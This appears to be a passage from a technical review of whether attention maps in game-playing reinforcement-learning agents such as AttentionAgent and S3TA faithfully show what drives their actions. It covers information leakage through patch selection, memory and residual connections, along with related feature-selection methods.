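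The ten selected patches cast only ten of the 529 votes that determine the selection, and the unselected patches cast the other 98%. The agent's decisions therefore depend partly on the unselected patches, which contradicts the statement by Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, that the agent decides "solely on these patches, ignoring the rest".

A discarded patch can affect the ranking through its own vote, which can change any one total by at most 1. It also receives a share of the other patches' votes, and if a change in its content raises its total above the tenth-ranked patch's, it takes that patch's place. Only the order of the totals matters, so most small changes to a discarded patch have no effect on the action, but occasionally one changes it abruptly.

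### How much ten positions can encode

The number of possible selections sets a ceiling on the information that the controller can receive from one frame:

$$\log_2 \binom{529}{10} \approx 69 \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2 \frac{529!}{519!} \approx 90 \text{ bits}$$

The lower figure applies if the order of the ten patches is ignored, and the higher one if it counts. AttentionAgent sorts the patches before it passes on their positions, so the positions can carry at most about 90 bits.

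The choice of patches can carry at most about 90 bits, while the shrunken frame takes 221,184 bits to store, about 2,400 times as much. But choosing one of DoomTakeCover's three actions takes less than 1.6 bits, so 90 bits leave plenty of room for facts about discarded patches.

The agent cannot use the whole capacity, because its selector has no information about position. The selector ranks patches only by comparing their content, so if two patches swapped places, each would keep its rank. It therefore cannot use an arbitrary code, such as selecting the top left patch whenever a fireball approaches from the right. The selected positions can still indicate where patches of a certain appearance are and, by omission, where there are none.

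### Driving by the gaps

In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, agents seem to have steered mainly by using the positions missing from their selected patches. The experiment replaced the grass around the CarRacing track with random noise. An agent trained on the normal game attended only to the noise and scored −58 ± 12. Tang and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch on the noisy game, with 5, 10 or 20 selected patches. These agents also attended to the noise and never to the road, yet they drove around much of the track.

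CarRacing awards 1,000 points in total for visiting every tile of the track and deducts 0.1 points per step, for up to 1,000 steps. If an episode lasts all 1,000 steps, a score of 577 means the car covered about 68% of the track.

| Training | Patches selected | Score | Approximate share of the track covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game, tested on noise | 10 | −58 ± 12 | 4% |
| Noise | 5 | 452 ± 210 | 55% |
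| Noise | 10 | 577 ± 243 | 68% |
| Noise | 20 | 660 ± 259 | 76% |

For comparison, the standard agent scores 914 ± 15 on the normal game, which counts as solved above 900.

Tang and Ha suggest that the agent estimates where the lane is from the number of selected patches on the left and right of the screen. The road is plain, so its patches never rank among the top ten, and the side with more road tends to receive fewer patches because it has less noise. Suppose the road covers 30% of the left half of the screen and 10% of the right half, and that the ten patches fall at random on the noise. Each patch then has a 44% chance of landing on the left, so the left half receives 4.4 patches on average instead of 5. The standard deviation is about 1.6 patches, so a single frame is only weak evidence of where the lane is. The estimate becomes more precise with the square root of the number of patches,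 which fits the rise in scores from 5 patches to 20. If the noise changes from frame to frame, the LSTM can also improve the estimate by pooling several frames.

The agent might instead be driving almost blind. The track is a closed loop that the car always follows counter-clockwise, so steering gently to the left would cover some of it without any visual information. Tang and colleagues do not report a blind agent's score, but their agent's score rose both times they added patches, which would not help a blind agent. If the uncertainties are standard deviations over 100 episodes, as in their other tests, the two increases are roughly four and two standard errors, so lucky episodes are unlikely to explain them. Lucky training runs still could, if there was only one agent per setting.

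Alternatively, the agent may have preferred patches on the roadside. A patch that is mostly noise could include a strip of road, and the coordinates of several such patches would trace the edge of the lane. The statement that the agent attended only to noise counts against this, but a thin strip would be easy to overlook. Feeding random coordinates to the controller during play would measure how much of the score depends on which patches are selected. Comparing the selected patches with the outline of the road would test the roadside explanation.

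If Tang and Ha are right, this is a pure case of leakage, because the road determines the steering but the map is dark over the road on every frame. The map is still complete, since the controller receives nothing from the frame except the marked patches. A person who knew that the controller infers the road from the gaps between patches could find it the same way. The mistake would be to treat the bright patches as the things that mattered.

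### Edits the agent tolerated and edits it did not

In the normal games, the highest-ranked patches make more sense to a human viewer. They contain the red and white markers at the turns in CarRacing and the fireballs in DoomTakeCover. Tang and colleagues tested whether the agent depended on anything else by altering the games without retraining it. The table compares the agent with a world model agent, which learns to compress and reconstruct the screen and then acts on the compressed version.

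| Game | AttentionAgent | World model agent |
|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, unchanged | 914 ± 15 | 901 ± 37 |
| Altered colours of road and grass | 866 ± 112 | 655 ± 353 |
| Black bars at both sides | 900 ± 35 | 166 ± 137 |
| Red blob in the background | 898 ± 53 | 446 ± 299 |
| DoomTakeCover, unchanged | 1,125 ± 589 | 959 ± 564 |
| Higher walls | 934 ± 560 | 243 ± 104 |
| Different floor texture | 1,120 ± 613 | 218 ± 69 |
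| Floating text | 1,035 ± 627 | 240 ± 63 |

Most of these edits change areas that the agent rarely selects, so they come close to directly testing whether the agent depends on them. The small losses are good evidence that these particular changes seldom affected its play. Evidently, few patches in a black bar or a new floor outrank a fireball or a turn marker, so the top ten patches stay much the same.

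Some modifications did lower the agent's scores, however. With altered colours, the average fell by only 5%, but the spread between episodes grew from 15 to 112, so some drives must have gone badly. Higher walls lowered the score by about 17%. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose modifications that suit attention-based methods.

In two other edits, the new content outranked the old and the agent failed. When Tang and colleagues drew a second lane beside the real one, the selected patches moved to the false lane, and the car crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the background with online videos, the patches settled on a cat's white belly and the car stopped.

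Like the fish drawn into Seaquest, these edits reveal a dependence that was already there. The map of the unedited game showed the grass beside the road as dark, but the steering worked only if nothing on the grass looked more like a road than the road did.

A bright patch can also mislead viewers about what information the agent uses. In DoomTakeCover, the agent often selects the portrait in the panel at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses the portrait's fixed position as a reference point to judge the distance to fireballs. If so, the portrait's content matters only because it reliably attracts the votes that get the patch selected.

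### Feature leakage and label leakage

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) describes the problem in a general form, for systems with two parts. A selector picks some features of an input, such as the pixels of an image, and a predictor uses the selected features to predict a label, such as the digit in the image. In AttentionAgent, the patches are the features, the controller is the predictor, and the action takes the place of the label.

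Let $x_{\text{in}}$ be the values of the selected features, $x_{\text{ex}}$ the values of the others, $y$ the label and $h$ the selection itself. A selector has no feature leakage if knowing which features it selected adds nothing to what the selected values already reveal about the others:

$$p(x_{\text{ex}} \mid x_{\text{in}}) = p(x_{\text{ex}} \mid x_{\text{in}}, h)$$

It has no label leakage if the same holds for the label:

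$$p(y \mid x_{\text{in}}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{in}}, h)$$

Oosterhuis and colleagues give an example with two independent random bits, where the label is their sum. The selector follows a fixed rule:

| First bit | Second bit | Selected | Predictor receives | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first | 1, blank | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second | blank, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second | blank, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | neither | blank, blank | 0 |

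The predictor can always output the correct label because each of the four cases gives it a different input, even though the label is the sum of both bits and the selector hides five of the eight values in the table. In the top row, the selector shows only that the first bit is 1. By itself, that value would leave the second bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the label could be 1 or 2. But the selector shows the first bit alone only when both are 1, so the input also reveals that the second bit is 1 (feature leakage) and that the label is 2 (label leakage). In the bottom row, the selector shows neither bit, and the predictor can still output the correct label.

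Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if

$$p(h \mid x_{\text{in}}) = p(h \mid x_{\text{in}}, x_{\text{ex}}, y)$$

In words, the probability of a selection may depend only on the values it includes. One counterexample shows that AttentionAgent fails this condition. If, in any frame, a fireball is painted over a discarded patch so that the patch enters the top ten, the original ten patches remain on the screen unchanged, but the probability that the agent selects exactly those ten drops from 1 to 0.

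Every rule that ranks candidates against each other has the same problem, because its choice depends on values outside the selection. Drawing a location at random from softmax weights, as the hard-attention agent of Sorokin and colleagues does, has this problem too. Oosterhuis and colleagues point out that an ordinary normalising sum includes all the candidates, so each probability depends on the ones that aren't selected. Soft attention weights depend on the whole screen for the same reason.

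Failing the condition shows that the selection *can* carry information about discarded patches, but not how much it carries or whether the controller uses it. The noise experiment is the best evidence that AttentionAgent's controller can learn to use this information.

### A digit from one pixel

A selector and a predictor that are trained together can learn to use the selection as a code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined L2X, an earlier method that trains both parts this way. When L2X could select only one pixel from each 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit, it still named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model that used the full image.

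No single pixel can reveal that much about a digit, so the selector must have classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. Identifying one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits, and the position of one pixel among 784 can carry 9.6 bits. A viewer would think the marked pixel was the crucial part of the image, although its content is almost irrelevant.

Jethani and colleagues analyse such systems when training penalises the number of selected features. They prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as there are possible labels, the best strategy selects at most one feature, because the selector can use a different feature to signal each label.

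The second result concerns features that only determine which *other* features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. A heart scan is the best basis for predicting survival when the troponin value is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more informative when it is normal. The selector can use the troponin value to select only the scan or only the X-ray. This choice gives the predictor enough information to infer whether troponin was abnormal, so the best strategy leaves troponin out of the explanation even though it affected every prediction.

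Something similar to the second result could happen in a game. If a warning light determined whether an agent should watch the left or the right of the screen, the agent's selector could respond to the light without ever selecting it, and the map would never mark the light.

AttentionAgent is less prone to such codes than L2X. It always selects the same number of patches, so training does not reward it for leaving any out. Its selector has only 1,184 parameters and, unlike L2X's, cannot assign a meaning to each pixel position. However, L2X passes on the value of the selected pixel, while AttentionAgent passes on no content, so AttentionAgent's selector and controller have to use the selection as a code. In the normal games this code is fairly easy to interpret, because a selected position usually means that something like a fireball or a turn marker is there.

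### Random masks

Jethani and colleagues proposed a test called EVAL-X for detecting hidden codes. It trains a separate evaluator on inputs with a random half of the features removed. Because the gaps are random, the evaluator cannot learn to attach any meaning to them. The evaluator then receives the features the original selector chose. If those features are informative in themselves, it should predict the label nearly as well as the original predictor.

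On the digits, L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to guessing. INVASE, another method that trains both parts together, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. REAL-X, a method Jethani and colleagues built that trains the predictor itself on random masks, fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. They found a similar problem on chest X-rays, where L2X dropped from 75.0% to 54.0% on a choice between two diagnoses. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections by their usefulness for the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57.

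Training the predictor on random masks does not stop a selector from choosing evidence to suit an answer it has already computed. In the two-bit example, a predictor trained this way and scored by squared error will predict 1 when it receives nothing, because 1 is the average sum. A selector with access to both bits can show nothing when the sum is 1 and both bits otherwise. The prediction is then always right, although the selector shows only one bit on average. The selection still depends on hidden values, even though the predictor has learned no code.

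Oosterhuis and colleagues found evidence that REAL-X does benefit from leakage. On a small problem with ten binary features, they calculated the best accuracy that any leak-free selector can reach with a given number of features. REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and a fourth method all exceeded this limit.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) uses film reviews to show a similar weakness in EVAL-X itself. One method built explanations from the predicted label alone, apparently by choosing words that tend to occur with that label. Apart from the label, the explanations did not reflect how the model reached its prediction. EVAL-X did not flag them at any length from 10 to 100 words, because words that point to the right label also help its evaluator predict that label.

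For AttentionAgent, a strict version of EVAL-X would give an evaluator the coordinates of ten randomly chosen patches. These coordinates would not depend on what was on the screen, so the evaluator could learn nothing about the road from them. By this standard, all the visual information that AttentionAgent uses is leakage.

### Unmasking step by step

A selector can meet the no-leakage condition if it never has access to the values it leaves out. Oosterhuis and colleagues built such a method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion). It starts with every feature hidden. At each step, it uses only the values already revealed to decide whether to stop or reveal more features. It can't hide a feature once it has revealed it, so the final selection includes every feature whose value influenced the selection.

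On small pictures of clothing, SUWR revealed one 3 × 3 patch per step. It correctly classified a pair of trousers from two patches, and a bag from three patches on its edges and one empty patch above it. With six patches, it was more accurate than a method that always selects the same ten patches. A system can therefore be guaranteed free of leakage and still be accurate.

The drawback is that SUWR must make its first choice in the same way for every image, because it has no information yet. Oosterhuis and colleagues find this counter-intuitive but apparently unavoidable. They prove that if a selector may choose only one feature, and any combination of feature values can occur, a leak-free choice cannot depend on the input.

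This is a serious handicap in a game where an object can appear anywhere. If a fireball appears in one of 529 patches and nothing else indicates where it is, ten revealed patches will include it only 1.9% of the time. AttentionAgent finds it on every frame because its selector compares all the patches. Real games offer more clues, and an agent that examines the screen in glimpses can also remember where the fireball was a moment ago.

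### Realistic replacements

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, keep a selector that sees everything and try to conceal its choices from the predictor. Most earlier methods replace a discarded value with a fixed one, usually zero, which makes the selection easy to recognise. Hide&Seek replaces it with a random value drawn from the same feature's usual range, so the predictor cannot easily tell which values are real. (During training, it blends real and random values in adjustable proportions, so that ordinary gradient methods work.)

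They tested it on artificial data in which the sign of one "switch" feature determined which other features mattered, as in the troponin problem. They prove that, with fixed replacement values, a system can leave out the switch feature at least half the time in this data without losing accuracy. INVASE identified the feature as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, both close to the predicted level. Hide&Seek identified it in almost every case, even when the features were strongly correlated. REAL-X always identified it, and Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage. Identifying the switch feature is a weaker standard than the one Oosterhuis and colleagues applied, because a method can include that feature and still choose its other evidence selectively.

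Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible if the replacements followed the true distribution given the selected values. Their derivation treats the selection as fixed, but a selector can still transmit information by choosing when to keep a value. For example, a selector could receive two independent random bits and always replace the second with a new random bit. It keeps the first bit if it equals the original second bit, and otherwise replaces the first with a random bit too. Both bits still look random to the predictor, but the first matches the hidden second bit 75% of the time instead of 50%.

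The practical version also has a weakness with images, because it draws each replacement independently and an independently drawn pixel can stand out from its neighbours. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor could in principle learn to spot unlikely combinations, though they found no sign of this in their correlated data. The method also cannot be applied directly to AttentionAgent, whose controller receives coordinates and so has no discarded values to replace.

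### Position as the intended content

One can object that the no-leakage condition is the wrong standard for AttentionAgent. Tang and colleagues chose coordinates for simplicity, and mention colour histograms or the output of convolutional layers as alternatives. If the agent's purpose is to report where the most important things are, information in the choice of patches is the intended output. Any detector that reports a ball in one corner also implies that it found no better candidate elsewhere. The condition would rule out every such detector, however sensible.

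This is a good defence of the design. For the normal games, it also supports a modest reading of the map, that the agent acts on the positions of the ten highest-ranked patches, but not the stronger claim that the agent ignores the rest of the screen. The modest reading also reveals little about how the controller uses a position. In DoomTakeCover, a bright patch may mark a fireball to avoid or a portrait that serves as a landmark. On the noisy track, the bright patches are probably useful only because they leave the road empty. The map has the same form in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires altering the screen and watching how the selection and the action respond.

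## Memory and queries that carry earlier frames

An attention map covers one frame, but S3TA's action can depend on anything its top LSTM has read since the episode began. The queries at step $t$ come from that LSTM's state at step $t-1$, so earlier frames also influence where the agent reads now. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) criticise S3TA on this point in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They argue that the agent computes its attention weights from the observations and its memory, but the explanation leaves out both, so "the soundness of this approach is not clear".

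### What the top LSTM can hold

If every episode starts from the same internal state, the policy at step $t$ is a function of three histories:

$$\pi_t = G\big(a(1),\dots,a(t);\;\; u(1),\dots,u(t-1);\;\; r(1),\dots,r(t-1)\big)$$

Here $a(k)$ stands for the four answers at step $k$, $u(k)$ for the action and $r(k)$ for the reward. The LSTM also receives the queries, but the agent computes them from the LSTM's previous state, so they add no new information about the game. The previous action adds only the result of a random draw, since earlier inputs already determined its probabilities.

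If no head ever gives weight to a region, and the other premises hold, the region's content never appears in an answer, so the LSTM behind the bottleneck cannot store it. But content that enters through a small weight or a mixed cell on one frame can stay in memory and affect an action many steps later.

The reward is a small exception, because it comes directly from the game. If a shot destroys an enemy in a corner that no head attends to, the agent can still learn of the hit from the points. Mott and colleagues clip rewards to between −1 and 1. If the LSTM receives the clipped values and they are whole numbers, each reward carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, enough to distinguish a hit from a miss.

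### A gauge read nine steps earlier

Suppose an agent flies a ship, with a fuel gauge in the corner of the screen, and memory is the only route for leakage. At step 1, the agent attends only to the gauge, which is nearly empty. From step 2 to step 10 it attends only to the ship, and at step 10 it turns towards a fuel depot. With a full tank, it would have flown straight on. In S3TA, ten steps would last 40 game frames, or about two thirds of a second.

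| Method | Result | What an observer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Map at step 10 | Ship bright, gauge dark | The gauge's present reading did not affect the turn |
| Maps summed over steps 1 to 10 | Ship 90%, gauge 10% | The agent read the gauge at some point |
| LSTM state reset just before step 10 | Ship flies straight on | The turn depended on something before step 10 |
| Replay with a full gauge painted in at step 1 only | Ship flies straight on | The turn depended on the gauge's reading at step 1 |

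The map at step 10 is correct about the current frame, but it doesn't show why the ship turned. The summed map includes the gauge but gives it much less weight than the ship. If the agent had also briefly attended to the score at step 5 but not used it, the score would have the same 10% as the gauge. Over a whole game, the sum would probably cover most of the screen and so rule out very little.

A reset erases everything in the LSTM, including how fast the ship was moving. It also changes the queries at step 10, so the agent may look somewhere else. Even an agent that didn't use the gauge might act differently after a reset, because it rarely encountered a blank memory together with a mid-game frame during training.

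The replay avoids these problems by changing one region of one earlier frame and keeping the other frames, the actions and the rewards as recorded. If the probability of turning at step 10 drops from 90% to 10%, and flying straight is the only alternative, the total variation distance is 0.8. However, the observer must already suspect the gauge before testing it. The summed map helps find regions to test, but for S3TA it may omit some, because the convolutional LSTM before the bottleneck can store information from regions that no head attended to.

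### The top-down ablation

Mott and colleagues tested two variants without top-down queries, which removes the connection from the top LSTM to the attention step. One variant uses fixed queries, and the other weights cells by key size. The table lists the human-normalised scores for each game after two billion training steps.

| Game | Top-down queries | Fixed queries | Key size only |
|---|---|---|---|
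| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |
| Median, as reported | 541.1% | 274.7% | 274.5% |
| Mean | 975.5% | 615.2% | 561.0% |

The near-identical medians of about 275% are a poor summary because the median game for both variants happens to be Enduro, where all three agents tie. In five other games, the full agent scored roughly 1.5 to 6 times as much as the variants, which is better evidence that top-down queries help.

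Mott and colleagues attribute the reversal on Seaquest to the game's regular enemy patterns, which leave little need for sequential decisions. But the key-size variant also lacks top-down queries and scored only 49.4%, so removing those queries cannot alone explain the fixed-query agent's 1,435.9%. The full agent did far better on Seaquest in the main comparison, so differences between training runs may explain much of the gap.

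Both variants keep the top LSTM and the convolutional LSTM, so both have memory. The comparison shows that in most of these games an agent plays better when its memory can direct its attention. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, where the paper appeared, pointed out that top-down queries both reflect the state of the task and change over time. The reviewer proposed testing an agent with a separate learned mask for each time step, so that the mask would change on a fixed schedule whatever happened in the game.

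In their reply, also published by NeurIPS, Mott and colleagues argue that change over time cannot be the key factor, because both variants can carry information forward in the convolutional LSTM and so shift their attention from step to step. They concede that the information spreads only through neighbouring cells. A variant whose attention can change only in this limited way does not fully separate the two explanations, so the reviewer's test would still be informative.

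The ablation provides no evidence about leakage, because it measures scores and not whether the action depends on dark regions. A fixed-query agent would find it harder to switch attention from the gauge to the ship at the right moment, but once it had read the gauge, its top LSTM could store the reading just as well.

### A recurrent Q-network with a real gauge

The agent of Sorokin and colleagues is a simpler case than S3TA, because it has no memory before the attention step. Its vision network processes one frame at a time, and its LSTM receives only the attention-weighted average of the cells. Everything the agent remembers about the game, including which way a ball is moving, must therefore have passed through the attention step. In simplified notation, the weight of cell $i$ is

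$$A_i(t) \propto \exp\Big(w^{\mathsf{T}}\tanh\big(U v_i(t) + W h(t-1)\big)\Big)$$

where $v_i(t)$ is the cell's content, $h(t-1)$ is the LSTM's previous state, and $w$, $U$ and $W$ are learned. The agent uses each state $h$ twice, to estimate the value of every action and to set the attention weights on the next frame.

Sorokin and colleagues show a sequence from Seaquest that resembles the gauge example. The soft-attention agent first attends mostly to the oxygen indicator and a little to nearby enemies, then shifts its attention to the submarine as it rises. Someone who examined only a later frame would miss that the oxygen level was the likely reason for surfacing. Sorokin and colleagues did not alter the indicator to confirm this. The indicator also stays on the screen, so the agent can look at it again instead of remembering it.

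The training method made long memories difficult to learn. The agent trained on stretches of four steps, each starting from a blank LSTM state, so no training signal ran directly from an action to a reading more than three steps earlier. Training on ten-step stretches improved the Breakout scores somewhat, but the scores remained below those of the standard network, which receives four frames at once. S3TA trained on much longer stretches, but Mott and colleagues still suspect that attention makes it harder to learn from delayed rewards, because the agent must attend to the right place before it can connect that place with the reward.

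Memory alone does not seem to explain the soft-attention agent's success on Seaquest. A recurrent network without attention scored 1,421, about a fifth of the soft-attention agent's score. On Gopher it scored 3,512, compared with 5,356 for the soft-attention agent, but on Breakout it scored 72, well above the soft-attention agent. These comparisons are rough because the networks also differed in software and in how often training updated them.

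### Attention over past steps

An agent can also store its past observations separately and attend to them, which produces an attention map over time. In *Attention or memory?*, Bramlage and Cortese (2020) built such an agent for a T-maze, a task modelled on rodent experiments. The agent has to run a figure of eight, collecting rewards alternately at the top left and top right. It sees only two squares in each direction, so at the junction it needs to remember where it found the last reward. Its only memory is its last 32 observations, which it attends over at every step.

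The attention maps highlighted the most recent sighting of a reward throughout the run, not just at the junction. Two of the four heads also attended to earlier passages through the central corridor. When the agent took so long that the reward sighting dropped out of the 32-step window, it chose left or right at random. This works like a selective memory reset, because it removes the sighting that had guided the choice.

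It was still unclear from the maps how the agent used its other memories. When Bramlage and Cortese replaced each remembered observation that had no reward event with a random one of the same kind, the trained agent could no longer solve the task. They conclude that the agent also needs a more general memory of the maze. But the scrambled history was unlike anything the agent had seen in training, and that alone could have caused the failure. An agent trained with scrambled observations from the start eventually learned the task, possibly by using the time between rewards. The first agent may therefore have depended on memories that the task does not strictly require.

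Bramlage and Cortese also question the label "top-down" for S3TA's queries, because the same reward training shapes both the queries and the image features. The label does not always imply memory. Their later paper, *Generalized attention-weighted reinforcement learning* (2021), uses it for attention that depends only on which feature an input represents, such as the ball's position, and not on the input's current value.

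Cutting off old observations completely can hurt an agent's performance. In *Learning to Focus*, De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek (2025) modified UniZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of the game and attends over past observations and actions. In one version, each attention head learned a cutoff beyond which earlier steps get a weight of exactly zero. Another version added a smooth bell-shaped preference for steps a certain distance back. Over 26 Atari games with only 100,000 training steps each, the smooth version raised the mean human-normalised score from 0.13 to 0.23. The cutoffs often removed useful information, and adding one to the smooth version made it perform worse.

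Even with a hard cutoff on how far back each layer attends, an old frame could still have influence. UniZero stacks several attention layers, so after the first layer the vector for a recent step can contain information from earlier steps. If each layer reaches six steps back, two layers reach twelve. A map of the last layer's weights over time therefore has the same weakness as a map over cells with large receptive fields, because the weight on one position can reflect information from others.

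### Playing without the screen

A recurrent agent may not need the current frame. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) converted trained Atari agents into finite-state machines, which have a limited number of memory states and list the observations that lead from one to another. The machines for Bowling and Freeway did not use the image. The Freeway agent always moved up, and the Bowling agent played an opening sequence and then repeated a loop. The agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing used both memory and observations.

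Danesh and colleagues applied a similar method to seven Atari games. One of their machines for Space Invaders had 102 decision points, which are memory states where the next state depends on the observation. They deleted all but one branch at every decision point. The machine then played without using the screen, and its score stayed at 1,820. Machines for the other six games also kept their scores after this change. They conclude that the agents did not use observations for any strategically useful purpose.

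The result shows only that a high score in a deterministic game is no evidence that an agent uses its observations. The games were deterministic, so replaying a recorded list of actions would reproduce any agent's score, however much its actions had depended on the screen. The original Space Invaders machine did branch on observations, and changing the screen could have changed its actions.

An attention map would not show that an agent is playing from memory, because the map has bright areas even if the LSTM does not use the answers. S3TA reacted to the fish painted into Seaquest, which is good evidence that it was not simply replaying a memorized sequence, at least in that game.

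### Glimpses that depend only on earlier glimpses

Memory can also make an agent's record more complete if the agent never has access to the whole image. Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, built a network that takes in one small window, or glimpse, at a time. A recurrent network combines each glimpse $g_t$ with its previous state and then chooses the next location $l_t$ at random from a distribution that depends on the new state:

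$$h_t = f_h(h_{t-1}, g_t), \qquad l_t \sim p\big(\cdot \mid f_l(h_t)\big)$$

When a network sees an image only through a single small window, its choice of where to look can depend only on pixels it has already read. The design therefore meets the no-leakage condition, and the full sequence of glimpses contains all the image content behind the decision. On 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, one randomly placed 8 × 8 glimpse gave an error rate of 42.85%. Six glimpses, which cover at most 49% of the image, reduced it to 1.29%, compared with 1.35% for a network that received the whole image. Showing only the last glimpse as the basis of the decision would leave out most of the evidence, because that glimpse covers only 8% of the image.

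In harder tasks, Mnih and colleagues added windows around the same point, each twice as wide as the one before, and shrank them all to the size of the smallest.

| Task | Image | Sharp window | Widest window | Largest share of image in one glimpse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred digits | 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 | 8 × 8 | 8% |
| Digits with clutter | 60 × 60 | 12 × 12 | 48 × 48 | 64% |
| Digits with more clutter | 100 × 100 | 12 × 12 | 96 × 96 | 92% |
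| Catch (game) | 24 × 24 | 6 × 6 | 24 × 24 | 100% |

In the game Catch, Mnih and colleagues' agent can see the whole screen at low resolution, although they write that it "never senses the environment in full". The player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball one pixel in size. When the glimpse is centred on the screen, the widest window reduces each 4 × 4 block to one number, which can be enough to locate the ball to within four pixels. The best agent caught the ball about 85% of the time. A map that marked only the sharp window would cover 6% of the screen and leave out this low-resolution information. Mnih and colleagues also suggest that the network copes with clutter by not looking at it, though the wider windows probably included much of the clutter.

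### Adding a coarse view of the whole image

Later designs gave the network a low-resolution copy of the whole image on purpose, because a network that sees only small glimpses has no good way to choose the first one. In *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*, Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014) added a context network that processes such a copy before the first glimpse. They recognised that the copy offers a "short cut", since the network can learn the answer from it more easily than by combining several glimpses.

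Their remedy was to split the memory into two layers. The lower layer starts blank, receives the glimpses and produces the answer. The upper layer starts with the coarse view, receives the lower layer's output and chooses the next location. Nothing flows directly from the upper layer to the lower one, so the coarse view can influence the answer only through the choice of glimpses. On a task with two digits in a noisy 100 × 100 image, the error rate was 9% for the earlier model of Mnih and colleagues, 7% for the new model without the context network and 5% with it.

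This wiring blocks the direct shortcut, but the lower layer still receives each glimpse's coordinates along with its pixels, so the upper layer could in principle use its choice of locations to encode a guess about the digits. Identifying one of the task's 55 digit pairs takes only 5.8 bits, spread over four glimpses. Ba and colleagues do not report any such code, and the improvement from 7% to 5% may simply come from better-placed glimpses. Blanking the pixels while keeping the coordinates would show how much the coordinates reveal on their own.

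*Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (2015) also guards against a network that predicts the answer from the low-resolution input, "disregarding attention completely". The network in *Enriched Deep Recurrent Visual Attention Model for Multiple Object Recognition* (2017) keeps the two-layer arrangement, with the context network feeding only the layer that chooses locations. But its first glimpse covers the whole image and goes to the layer that produces the answer, so that layer can then hold a summary of the whole image, however narrow the later glimpses are.

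## Residual connections and other paths past the attention step

A whole-image glimpse that goes straight to the layer producing the answer is one way around attention. A much more common one is the residual connection, which adds the input of a step to its output:

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector at location $i$, and the sum is what that location reads from all locations through attention. If every weight on location $i$ is zero, its value vector $v_i$ drops out of all the sums, but $x_i$ still reaches $y_i$ at full strength. Such a connection is a skip path, meaning that it carries information past the attention weights. It breaks the first of the five premises, that the action uses only the output of the attention step. (Residual connections inside the vision network do not, because they end before the attention step begins.)

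### Three wirings with the same map

Suppose the player's cell has a feature of 4 and an attention weight of 1, while an enemy's cell has a feature of 10 and a weight of 0. If the enemy disappears, its cell's feature drops to 0. For self-attention, assume that both cells read only the player's cell and that each cell's value equals its feature.

| Wiring | Player's cell | Enemy's cell | Enemy's cell after the enemy disappears |
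|---|---|---|---|
| Features times mask, $M \cdot F$ | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Features times one plus mask, $(1+M) \cdot F$ | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Features plus self-attention | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The attention map is the same in all three cases, with a bright player and a black enemy. Only the plain mask hides the enemy from later layers. With the other two wirings, removing the enemy changes the output by the enemy's full feature value.

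The second wiring comes from image classifiers. *Residual Attention Network for Image Classification* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) stacks many masks in one network. Multiplying by a plain mask shrinks the features each time, so three masks of 0.5 leave an eighth of the original value. Adding 1 to each mask prevents this, and Wang and colleagues say that it also lets features bypass the mask.

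Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, compared a plain mask with $1+M$ on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. In their deepest network, the error rate was 24.14% without a mask, 23.28% with the plain mask and 22.82% with $1+M$. Compared with the plain mask, $1+M$ lowered the error rate at four of five depths, by 0.15 to 0.46 percentage points, and raised it at the fifth by 0.76. They adopted $1+M$, which gave their classifier very little extra accuracy and stopped the mask from excluding dark regions.

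A map from such a network shows emphasis, because the multiplier runs from 1 to 2 and the brightest cell is scaled at most twice as much as the darkest. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) objects that the network can no longer suppress any part of its input. It proposes instead subtracting a learned map with values between 0 and 1 from the direct connection. This restores multipliers from 0 to 1, which is arithmetically the same as a plain mask.

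### Masks on one branch only

Three of Fukui's co-authors later worked on Mask-Attention A3C, the Atari agent with sigmoid masks. It uses plain masks, so no skip path runs around a mask within its own branch. But Itaya and colleagues also trained versions that masked only the policy branch or only the value branch, leaving the other branch unmasked.

If only the value branch has a mask, the policy branch receives the complete feature map, so the mask does not limit what can affect the action. If only the policy branch has a mask, the unmasked value branch can influence the agent's actions only through training.

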